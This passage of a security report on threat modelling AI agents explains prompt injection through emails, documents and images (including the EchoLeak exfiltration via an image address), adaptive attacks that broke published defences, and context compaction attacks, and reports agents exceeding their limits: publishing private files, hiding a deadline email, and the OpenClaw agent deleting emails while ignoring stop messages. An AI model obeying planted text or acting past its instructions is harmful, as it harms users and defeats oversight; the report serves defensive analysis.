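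CSA's first case is a coding assistant for web development. Such an assistant often works at level 3, because it writes code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Its untrusted sources may include web pages, software packages and problem reports from strangers. Its consequential actions include running commands and publishing code. Doshi and colleagues describe an incident on the code-hosting site GitHub in which injected instructions led an agent to read sensitive files in a private repository and publish their contents in a public one. Reading private files and publishing code are both normal for a coding assistant, so a review of each tool alone could have missed the risk. A taint trace would show a path from a stranger's text, through private files, to a public page. The owner could break that path by withholding private files from any run that has read public reports, or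 by requiring approval before the agent publishes anything.

In client onboarding, much of the input comes from people the organisation does not yet know. One risk is that a flood of inputs overloads the agent, which OWASP's older list calls resource overload. CSA rates the impact as Severe (4) and the likelihood as Likely (4), making the risk High. Rate limits, which cap how many requests the system accepts in a given time, reduce the risk to Medium.

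That result seems reasonable, because a rate limit makes a flood less likely to stop the service, but an outage would still be damaging. An attacker with many addresses could stay under a limit set for each sender. A limit on total requests would stop that attacker from exhausting the system, but it could turn away genuine clients during the attack. A team copying this score should therefore state which kind of limit it means.

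For fraud detection, CSA scores the risk from tools that are malicious or have more power than they need. The impact is again Severe (4), but the likelihood is only Possible (3), so the risk starts at Medium-High and falls to Medium with controls. This entry combines two problems with different remedies. A team can limit the permissions of a sound tool that has too much power, but it needs to vet suppliers to keep out malicious tools. Two separate entries would be clearer, because a team that applied only one remedy could otherwise record the lower score for both problems and understate its remaining risk.

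### What the scores rest on

These scores are judgements, because nobody has reliable figures for how often an onboarding agent of a given design will be flooded with inputs, and a new model or tool can make past experience unreliable. The scores are also only ranks, so an impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad.

CSA's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment for CII*, a guide for operators of critical information infrastructure, strongly encourages organisations to score both likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. A common scale helps CSA combine the results and look for risks that affect a whole sector or the country, though two assessors may still apply it differently.

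A one-point difference in likelihood can move a risk into a different band. CSA's two examples both have an impact of 4, but the one with a likelihood of 4 is High and the one with a likelihood of 3 is Medium-High. Two people who agree about the damage could therefore rate the same risk differently. If the organisation's policy requires a director to approve every High risk, a director might not see the risk if it gets the lower rating.

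Two assessors could score the same threat differently, such as a stranger emailing the housing agent to get another resident's record. One might ignore existing controls and score the likelihood of an attempt as 4, because the office's address is public and an attempt takes little effort. The other might score the likelihood of success as 2, because the lookup tool already checks the sender's address. They could also differ on impact, because disclosing one record may be a minor incident for the office but dangerous for a resident hiding from a violent former partner.

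The team can avoid much of this disagreement by agreeing beforehand which event they are rating the likelihood of, over what period and with which controls, and whose harm they are rating. Assessors can then score separately and compare their reasons. The threat model should record the reason beside each score so that later readers can check whether it still holds.

Likelihood and impact scores also don't show whether anyone can undo an action. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by reversibility too. An agent that wrongly changes a database entry may do more immediate damage than one that sends a letter to the wrong person, but the office can restore the entry from a backup, while the recipient may already have read the letter. An irreversible action may therefore justify human approval even if its risk score is moderate.

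### Services whose workings the customer cannot see

Many organisations buy an agent as a finished service. The customer may not know how many models it contains, which tools it can call or what text it adds to the context window. The vendor can also change any of these after the customer has mapped the agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the area a system monitors, and that limited transparency makes compromised third-party components very hard to detect.

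The agencies also recommend incorporating only components whose risks the owner "fully understands and accepts". Read strictly, that would exclude most commercial agents, since customers rarely see enough of them to meet this standard. A more achievable aim is to map everything at the boundary and ask the vendor about the rest. The agencies suggest that operators use the advice for developers when choosing an agent, and much of it converts easily into questions:

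- What outside content can reach the model, and can the customer turn any of those sources off?
- Which tools can the agent call, who writes their descriptions, and can the agent load new tools or software packages by itself?
- What account does the agent use, and can the customer limit its permissions for each action?
- Can the customer block an action or require approval for it, and does software outside the model enforce that setting?
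- Does the log show every tool call and its result in a form that a person can read, including calls to the vendor's own suppliers?
- Will the vendor supply a software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in the product, and give notice before it changes the model or a tool?

A customer can test whether a setting blocks an action, but usually has to rely on the vendor's answers about what happens inside the service. Labels on tools are similarly hard to verify. MCP offers only a few optional labels, and its guidance is to treat tools as untrusted. Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use only tools from trusted vendors or require someone to certify the labels.

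If the vendor cannot or will not answer, the customer can draw the service as one closed box and treat all its output as tainted if any untrusted text goes in. The customer should also assume level 3, since nothing rules it out. The most effective control is to keep the consequential action outside the box. For example, a bought-in service could draft the housing office's replies, while the office's own software looks up the case, picks the recipient and sends the email. The vendor would still see any data passed to the service, so the office should pass only the data needed for the draft.

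### System-theoretic analysis with STPA-Sec

A taint trace follows untrusted data, so it can miss harm that doesn't involve any. Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to the colleagues involved. There is no attacker, and each tool works as intended.

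Faults like this come from how parts interact, which is partly why the Five Eyes agencies recommend STPA. Young and Leveson (2013) introduced the security version, STPA-Sec, in *Systems thinking for safety and security*. They argued that analysts should look beyond the threat that directly causes a loss to the structure that made the system vulnerable. Their method brings together people from security, operations and the relevant field. At the housing office, a caseworker might know that separated couples sometimes still share a mailbox, which would undermine a check based on the sender's address.

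*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes how an analyst using STPA works from losses to hazards (conditions that could lead to a loss), then to unsafe control actions, and finally to constraints that prevent them. A control action is a command from one part of a system to another, such as an agent's instruction to send an email. It can be unsafe in four ways: the system gives the command when it should not, fails to give it when it should, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or too late.

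Checking for missing and badly timed commands reveals faults that a list of attacks would probably omit. The housing agent might fail to tell an applicant about a missing document before the deadline, and she could lose a home without any breach of security. It might also send a status report just before a caseworker updates the record. In either case, reviewers checking individual components could find nothing wrong with the database or the email tool.

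Doshi and colleagues apply a simplified version to the calendar agent. They list everyone the agent affects and what each person values, then treat the opposite of each value as a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss, and the other participants value prompt notice, so a delay is also a loss. From these losses they derive two rules that software can enforce: an email must not contain information that is private from its recipient, and the agent must send each participant one email immediately after every change to an event. Both losses matter because a team that considered only privacy might block the emails and leave participants unaware that a meeting had changed.

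They then sort the agent's possible actions into four groups: those the software always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those a user must confirm. This reduces approval requests. The method works best for an agent with a narrow job, since nobody can write precise safety rules for an agent that might be asked to do anything.

With several agents, the chain of causes can be much longer. In one scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, a small coordination flaw makes agents keep replanning and handing unclear tasks to one another. The extra work strains the system until parts of it fail. Some agents then produce false outputs that others accept as true. While the system is weakened, one agent selects a malicious or badly configured tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and gains access to sensitive data. Fixing only the tool would leave the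 coordination flaw and the misplaced trust between agents, either of which could cause another failure. The agencies recommend a related method, Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), for tracing such causes after an incident.

Few organisations will apply STPA-Sec to every agent. MAESTRO, a threat-modelling method for AI agents, also covers interactions. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents, contrasts MAESTRO with STRIDE, an established method that covers components and data flows. A team already using STRIDE could keep its data-flow diagrams and add the interactions between agents.

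Some teams will want a language model to do part of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to that kind of tool and identifies hazards such as someone tampering with the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool emailing a report with unresolved errors. If the housing office used such a tool, it should treat vendor documents as untrusted input and have a caseworker check the losses and rules before relying on them.

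## Prompt injection through documents and emails

An agent that reads email takes in text from anyone who knows the address. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent that monitors a mailbox and downloads malware because an attacker put instructions in a phishing email. Ordinary phishing depends on an employee clicking a link, but this attack can work even if no employee opens the email.

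### How an email turns into an action

The phishing email triggers the agent, and the harness copies the message into the context window, next to the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions. It may also copy text that a person would not notice, such as white letters on a white background or a comment inside an attached file. The model then generates the next step from everything in the window. If part of the email reads like an instruction, that step may be a call to the download tool. The harness carries out the call under the agent's service account, so the call looks like a valid request from a known account to the rest of the network.

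Defenders can act at any point on this route. They can filter the mail, strip hidden text from it, choose a model that is better at ignoring such instructions, or block the account from downloading programs. Restricting the account still works after the attack has got past the other measures.

Documents and web pages can carry instructions in the same way, though the attacker has to wait for the agent to open them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's NCSC, describes a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The attack works without a tool call if the recruiter relies on the false score.

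All of these are indirect injections, since the attacker never uses the agent. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. The patching agent described earlier, which deleted firewall logs at an insider's request, is an example of direct injection. The insider openly added a harmful task to a normal one.

The two cases need different controls. For the patching agent, software should check the requester's authority before any tool call. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend checking callers against user groups, holding every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and running agents where they cannot write to logs. An injection filter would probably let the insider's request through because it looks like routine maintenance. In the phishing case, checking the user's identity would not stop the attack, because the user is entitled to have the mailbox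 monitored and the harmful instruction comes from someone else.

### What government tests and public competitions found

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published early measurements of agent hijacking in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The tests used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and meets hostile instructions in the data it reads. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of the models most resistant to such attacks at the time.

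The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then used some of the workspace tasks to write new attacks for this model, and tested them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, so the 11% had mostly measured how well the model resisted attacks that were already public. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they had not been designed for.

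CAISI also looked at five harmful tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. These averages can be misleading because the tasks differed greatly in both success rate and consequences. Running a malicious script worked often and would give an attacker control of the user's computer. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often, but CAISI argues that the consequences still justify protecting against it.

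Gray Swan AI, a security company that runs public attack competitions, has since organised much larger tests. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their operators' rules in 44 simulated deployments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 60,000 attempts succeeded and that every model failed repeatedly. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the success rates were 36.8% for indirect injections and 4.2% for direct ones.

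The comparison between direct and indirect attacks is rough because participants chose their own targets, but the gap is large enough to matter to a buyer. A buyer who sees an agent refuse a bad request from its user in a vendor's demonstration learns little about what the agent will do with the same request in an attachment.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a later competition with a harder goal, in which the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email causes the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

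The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed to cause, whereas a real attacker usually has to guess both.

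In another respect, the published rates are too low, because where a scenario had a concealment test, they count only the attacks that passed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its published rate, and the more robust models did so in 1% to 3%. If the harm is immediate, as when the housing agent sends a case record to a stranger, the rate of harmful actions is the right measure. Concealment matters more when a user who noticed the problem could still undo it.

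In the competition, attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that some of these attacks exploit general weaknesses in how models follow instructions. An attacker therefore does not need to know which model an office uses, and can develop an attack on another model before sending the first email.

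General ability poorly predicted resistance to prompt injection. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. Buyers should ask for a model's injection results rather than infer them from its overall ranking.

### Results in the 2026 system cards

Some AI developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Anthropic's cards have been the most detailed of those with published injection figures. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the first figures in the series, from late 2025. VentureBeat covered the card for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and also reported on Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the July figures for Opus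 5.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, limited coding environment | 0% | 0% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, attacks that adapt | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards | Not given | VentureBeat |
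| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan indirect injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark, same benchmark | Not given | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | Not given | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |

The last four rows are comparable with one another and show progress. Opus 5's rate was less than half its predecessor's, and an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. The other rows come from different tests and cannot be read as a trend. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 0.5% on one test and 7.03% on another, so a rate is of little use unless the test is named.

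Repeated attempts matter because attackers can easily send many emails. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attackers would have succeeded within 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%, presumably because some attacks consistently failed and others succeeded quite easily. An office therefore cannot calculate its long-term risk from a single-attempt rate and should ask vendors for results after many attempts.

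Attack success rates also depend on safeguards outside the model. In the coding test, these safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios, but Anthropic claims the model is nearly immune only when it runs in Anthropic's own software. A company that uses the same model through a different harness may not get the same result, so it should check which configuration a published figure describes.

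The next release brought a smaller change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the September launch announcement, describes the model as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states more precisely that it performed similarly or better on every injection test reported. The card also records that, in tests without the usual production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated as an agent. Resisting planted text and refusing a user's malicious request are separate properties, so an organisation that upgraded its model to protect against phishing emails could still have the patching agent's problem.

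Progress has also been uneven. Simula, a Norwegian research organisation, found in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and complained that Anthropic had reported its own under a reassuring headline. An office should repeat its injection tests whenever the vendor changes the model, even if the vendor calls the change an improvement.

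Comparisons between companies need particular care. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution in comparing models on a Gray Swan test that replays 85 recorded agent sessions and inserts attacks written by an automated attacker called Shade. Shade learned its methods against Claude models, and replaying a session on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour. A gap as wide as the one between 2% and 20% on Gray Swan's benchmark probably reflects a real difference, but a gap of one or two percentage points may not.

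### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Most of the figures above concern models. Organisations also add defences around a model, and many of these did very well in their developers' own tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden content). The research team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

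Developers had usually tested their defences on a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead tested twelve defences with attacks that changed in response to the defence. Their software proposed an attack, scored how close it came to working, kept the better versions and tried again. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

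| Type of defence against injection | Example | Fixed attacks | Attacks that adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark or repeat text so the model can tell the user's task from outside data | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Train the model on examples of attacks | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filter incoming text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Not given | Above 90% |
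| Filter incoming text with a separate detector | PIGuard | Not given | 71% |
| Run the model a second time on a harmless task and compare its tool calls | MELON | Not given | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The results from Nasr and colleagues show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of security. They do not imply that nine out of ten real attacks get past a commercial filter. The attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests their software received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A stranger writing to the housing office would lack these advantages. The researchers also tested only whether the defences could be broken, and did not measure the resources needed to break them.

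In a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together found a successful attack for every scenario, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. An organisation that tests its agent only with an automated scanner may miss attacks that a patient person would find.

Later work supports the general finding but does not settle how well newer defences perform. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a separate study that bypassed all eight indirect injection defences it examined. It also notes that researchers have done little adaptive testing of defences for web agents. The attacker in its own tests controls a pop-up and gets up to ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent, which is closer to what an outsider could manage.

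### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, which the usual access checks would not have stopped, shows how several defences can fail together in ordinary office software. Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files.

The attacker sent the employee an email that worked even if nobody opened it. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot's search function retrieved the email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email led the model to put information from those documents in the web address of an image. The employee's software then automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the information out of the company.

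The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions because it was worded as if for a human reader. Microsoft also restricted external links and images, but the researchers found formats and permitted addresses that bypassed the restrictions. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

The leak used an image and required no email or file-sharing tool. A threat model that listed only Copilot's official tools would have missed this route, because loading an image does not look like an action. A threat model needs a separate entry for anything that software automatically fetches or opens from the model's output.

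### Filters, instruction hierarchy and source trust

ASD's ACSC and its partners name three defences that act on the text reaching the model. They recommend checking and cleaning all inputs, with filters that look for injected instructions. They also want developers to set a clear instruction hierarchy and agents to consider how trustworthy each data source is.

The agencies expect input controls only to "partially mitigate" many common risks, and the evidence supports that wording. Nasr and colleagues found filters useful against unsophisticated attacks and easy to install, which are good reasons to use one. But a successful attack can look like a routine office note, such as a new policy requiring staff to delete a temporary file. A filter strict enough to catch such notes would also block many genuine emails. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker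 can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Instruction hierarchy depends mainly on training, so its value varies with the model. The 96% success rate of attacks against MetaSecAlign shows that it can fail badly, while the low rates for Opus 5 suggest that developers have become much better at this training. An office cannot inspect the training, so it can only choose a model with good test results, keep its own instructions clear, and mark outside content as data. David C thinks this marking is worthwhile because it makes attacks harder, as long as nobody treats it as a barrier.

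A source trust label, such as one marking an email as coming from a stranger, can be used in two ways. The harness can pass the label to the model and leave the model to take it into account, but this protection is another learned tendency that an attacker can try to manipulate. Alternatively, ordinary software can use the label to decide which tools are available during the run, so that no wording in the email can change the decision. The guidance does not distinguish clearly between the two, so a threat model should record which one the organisation uses.

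### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

David C recommends focusing on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. He cites a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. The housing agent's lookup tool already follows this rule, because it returns only cases linked to the sender's verified address.

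The rule works well when each run concerns one person. It is much harder to apply to an assistant like Copilot, which is useful because it combines emails from outsiders with internal documents. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from opening any confidential file after reading an outsider's email. That would have prevented EchoLeak, but also removed much of the product's value.

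CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to keep more of that usefulness. It divides the work between two models. One receives the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The other reads the outside data and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but cannot call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

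Suppose a manager asks an assistant to send the meeting notes to the address in a colleague's last email. The program finds the email, extracts the address, and sends the notes. A hostile instruction in the email cannot add a step that forwards the payroll file, because the model that wrote the program never processed the email. The instruction could still lead the second model to extract the wrong address. The policy has to block this, for example with a rule against sending internal notes outside the company.

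In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% completed by an agent without the defence. That loss seems acceptable for an agent that handles payments or confidential records, though it could be larger or smaller for another organisation's tasks. CaMeL works well when the steps of a task follow from the user's request, but poorly when they depend on what a document says, as when a manager asks an assistant to do whatever a client's email requests.

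CaMeL also protects actions better than content. In the competition's email scenario, it should stop the assistant from marking the deadline message as read, because the user only asked it to check for urgent emails. But a model still has to read the messages and judge which are urgent, and hostile text could influence that judgement. The recruitment system has the same weakness, because the harmful output there is the model's score.

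The housing agent poses a different problem. Every run begins with an email from outside, so there is no trusted request from which to write a program. The office would have to write the steps in advance, which amounts to the fixed workflow recommended earlier for routine enquiries. For a narrow job like this, a fixed workflow is probably cheaper than CaMeL and gives similar protection.

### Whether prompt injection can be prevented

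David C's main argument concerns the comparison many security specialists make between prompt injection and SQL injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name, and the database executes it. The attack is nearly 30 years old and peaked around 2010. It is now rare on websites because developers adopted parameterised queries, which send commands and data through separate channels, as described earlier. Specialists who remember this success may expect a similar fix for prompt injection.

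David C considers that expectation dangerous, because the model does not distinguish instructions from data, and filters, markers and training try to impose that distinction on it. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent the attack. He fears a wave of breaches like the one that preceded the fix for SQL injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

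Supporters of better training can point to the attack success rate of 0.2% per attempt reported since then, which is low enough to make many opportunistic attacks unprofitable. Better models also protect content, which CaMeL largely leaves exposed, and don't require anyone to write policies or give up tasks. If the rate keeps falling, an office might reasonably treat injection like other rare faults that it monitors and insures against.

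An injection is a deliberate attack rather than a random fault, which weakens this case. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it against every organisation with the same model, and making many attempts takes little more effort than making one. The low figures also apply only to the attacks testers had at the time, as the jump from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests showed. Developers can explain why parameterised queries stop SQL injection, but for a trained model they can report only that prompt injections have usually failed so far.

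Defence by design comes closer to offering that kind of explanation. Dziemian and colleagues also call for it, because attacks that work across many models suggest a shared weakness that training one model will not remove. However, the evidence for such designs is weaker than the reasoning behind them. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke worked by separating untrusted text from the choice of actions, so their study is not evidence for or against CaMeL. A design can also fail because a policy is badly written or because nobody thought to restrict an output, such as the image in EchoLeak.

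On balance, David C's advice is sound even if his prediction proves too pessimistic. An organisation can use better models to make a successful injection less likely and limit tools and accounts to reduce the damage. Where a single successful injection would be intolerable, the limits have to be enough on their own. He concludes that if no workable limit exists, the task may be a poor use for a language model. For an assistant that sorts newsletters, a well-tested model and a simple filter are probably enough.

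### What to record for each inbound channel

A threat model should have a separate entry for every channel through which outside text reaches the model. Email bodies, attachments, web pages and free text in forms differ in who can write to them and how much they can hide. The entry for the housing office's inbox might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the inbox |
|---|---|
| Who can write to it | Anyone; the mail system verifies some sender addresses |
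| What the model receives | Visible text only; the harness removes hidden text and does not open attachments |
| What else is in the context window | The one case linked to the sender's verified address |
| What the text could influence | The lookup, the wording of the reply, notes saved to memory |
| How data could leave | A reply to the address on file; no images or links that load automatically |
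| Limits enforced by software | Fixed recipient, one case per run, no access to other tools |
| Measures that only lower the odds | Injection filter, marking of outside text, the model's training |
| Test evidence | Model version, date, type of attack, number of attempts, safeguards in use |
| Signs of an attack | Refused lookups, failed tool calls, many similar emails |
| Residual risk and owner | A stranger controls a resident's mailbox; the head of housing accepts the risk |

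Limits enforced by software need a separate row from measures that only make a successful injection less likely, so that nobody mistakes a filter for an enforced limit. If the software row is empty, the office is relying entirely on the model and the filter, and the person who accepts the residual risk should know that. Human approval can go in the software row only if the harness prevents the agent from acting without it.

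Attachments need their own entry because they can hold far more text than an email and have more places to hide it. The case database also needs one, since an applicant may have typed instructions into a form months before the agent reads them. Text that the model receives through tool descriptions or saves to memory belongs in the entries for those components.

The office should also record how much an attacker can learn from each attempt. Automatically telling senders that a filter blocked their message gives them the kind of feedback that made the adaptive attacks so effective. A neutral acknowledgement and a limit on messages from each sender would slow an attacker down. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their wording, so failed tool calls in the log may reveal an attempt before it succeeds. This works only if somebody reads the log, and the office should record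 who is responsible for doing so.

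## Context overflow: lost instructions and exhausted resources

Context overflow has two forms, lost instructions and exhausted resources. When instructions are lost, an agent can break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context window. Both forms can happen by accident or be caused by an attacker.

### How a full window loses an instruction

Suppose an office has an agent work through a backlog of emails in one session. The model's context window holds 200,000 tokens. The office's instructions take 3,000, and each email with its attachment takes 8,000, which leaves room for 24 emails. The 25th would bring the total to 203,000, so the harness has to remove at least 3,000 tokens. In practice the window fills sooner, because replies and tool results also take space.

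What the agent loses depends on how the harness makes room:

- **Truncation** drops the oldest text first. Here the oldest text is the instructions, which are exactly 3,000 tokens long. All 25 emails stay, and the agent carries on without any rules.
- **Summarising**, or compaction, has a model rewrite older text in a shorter form. If the harness turns the instructions and the first 20 emails into a summary of 2,000 tokens, the instructions cannot all fit word for word. The summarising model in effect decides which rules the agent keeps.
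- **Pinning** exempts the instructions from removal. The harness drops or shortens the oldest email instead, so the agent may forget a detail of that email but keeps its rules.

With summaries of that size, and the last four emails always kept whole, the window would fill again at the 45th email and every 20 emails after that. Processing a backlog of 100 emails would require four compactions. Many harnesses compact long before the window is full. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites developers who start compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. With a threshold of 20,000, the third email would trigger compaction.

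### How often agents break a rule after compaction

Chen tested seven models on nine tasks. In each task the agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then worked through a long series of harmless steps, and then got a request that would break the rule. With the whole history in the context window, no model broke the rule. After one compaction, the agents broke it in 30% of episodes, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received the rule took the forbidden action in 47% of episodes, so compaction removed nearly two-thirds of the rule's effect.

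The results suggest that deleting the rule caused the violations. No agent broke the rule in the 90 episodes where a judging model found it in the shortened history, but agents broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was missing. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. An office should therefore ask its vendor which model writes the summaries, since testing the main model alone would not reveal this risk.

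After compaction, violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as not deleting a production database. Models learn many general norms in training and follow them without a reminder, but they know an office's spending limit only if it is in their context. A tester who tries only obviously dangerous requests could wrongly conclude that compaction is harmless.

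The 30% figure comes from deliberately severe compaction. In a separate test, shortening summaries from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of rules that survived from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%. An office that allows longer summaries should therefore expect fewer failures from a single compaction. Repeated compaction increases failures, with violations reaching 78% after four rounds, as many rounds as in the backlog example.

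Where an operator puts a rule also affects its reliability. Many harnesses exclude the system message, the operator's standing text at the start of a session, from compaction, and rules placed there stayed as reliable as before. The same rules became much less reliable when they arrived in a user's message, a memory entry or a tool's output. Keeping the oldest turn of the conversation also gave 0% violations, but Chen's rules always came at the start, so a rule that a user adds halfway through would not get the same protection.

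An attacker can exploit compaction by sending enough text to trigger it, or by planting text that persuades the summarising model to leave rules out. Chen's standard versions of these attacks did no more damage on average than ordinary compaction. Versions chosen to suit each model led to many more violations of company rules, at rates of 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 85% for GLM-5.1 and 100% for DeepSeek. The summarising step is therefore another point where untrusted text reaches a model, and it should be marked separately on the workflow map.

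### Long contexts that have not overflowed

Agents can also become less likely to follow an instruction that is still in the context window. Chen cites several studies of this effect. Gamage (2026) found that prohibitions weaken as a conversation gets longer, while rules that require an action persist. Hadeliya and colleagues (2025) found that agents' refusals become unstable in long contexts. In a 2025 report, the company Chroma called the drop in performance as input grows "context rot".

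Chen separated this effect from deletion by giving GLM-5.1 an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, and the model never broke the rule. That history fills only about 3% of a 200,000-token window, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model obeys a rule that appears before 24 long emails. Pinning prevents deletion, but an office that relies on very long sessions should also test whether the agent still follows a pinned rule when the window is nearly full.

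### The OpenClaw inbox case

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, connected OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, to her main inbox. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and a screenshot of the conversation. She had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, and TechBriefly's *openclaw ai agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for meta director* (2026) reports that it did so for weeks. Her main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and by her account the agent then lost the instruction.

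The screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete emails in bulk while Yue sends three messages in three minutes telling it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it reportedly tried to delete emails.

The ignored messages are well documented, but the explanation is Yue's own. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* gives the same cause without further technical evidence. Her explanation is plausible because her rule was in a user's message, where Chen found rules especially vulnerable. But compaction of older text does not explain why the agent continued after she sent new orders.

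In either case, a typed "stop" is only more text for the harness to pass to the model. A dependable stop has to bypass the model, for example by ending the agent's process or revoking its access token. TechBriefly reports that the agent later admitted the violation and saved a new rule against such bulk actions. The admission is not evidence of what caused the violation, and the new rule could be lost just as easily unless software enforces it.

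### Attacks that make a model overthink

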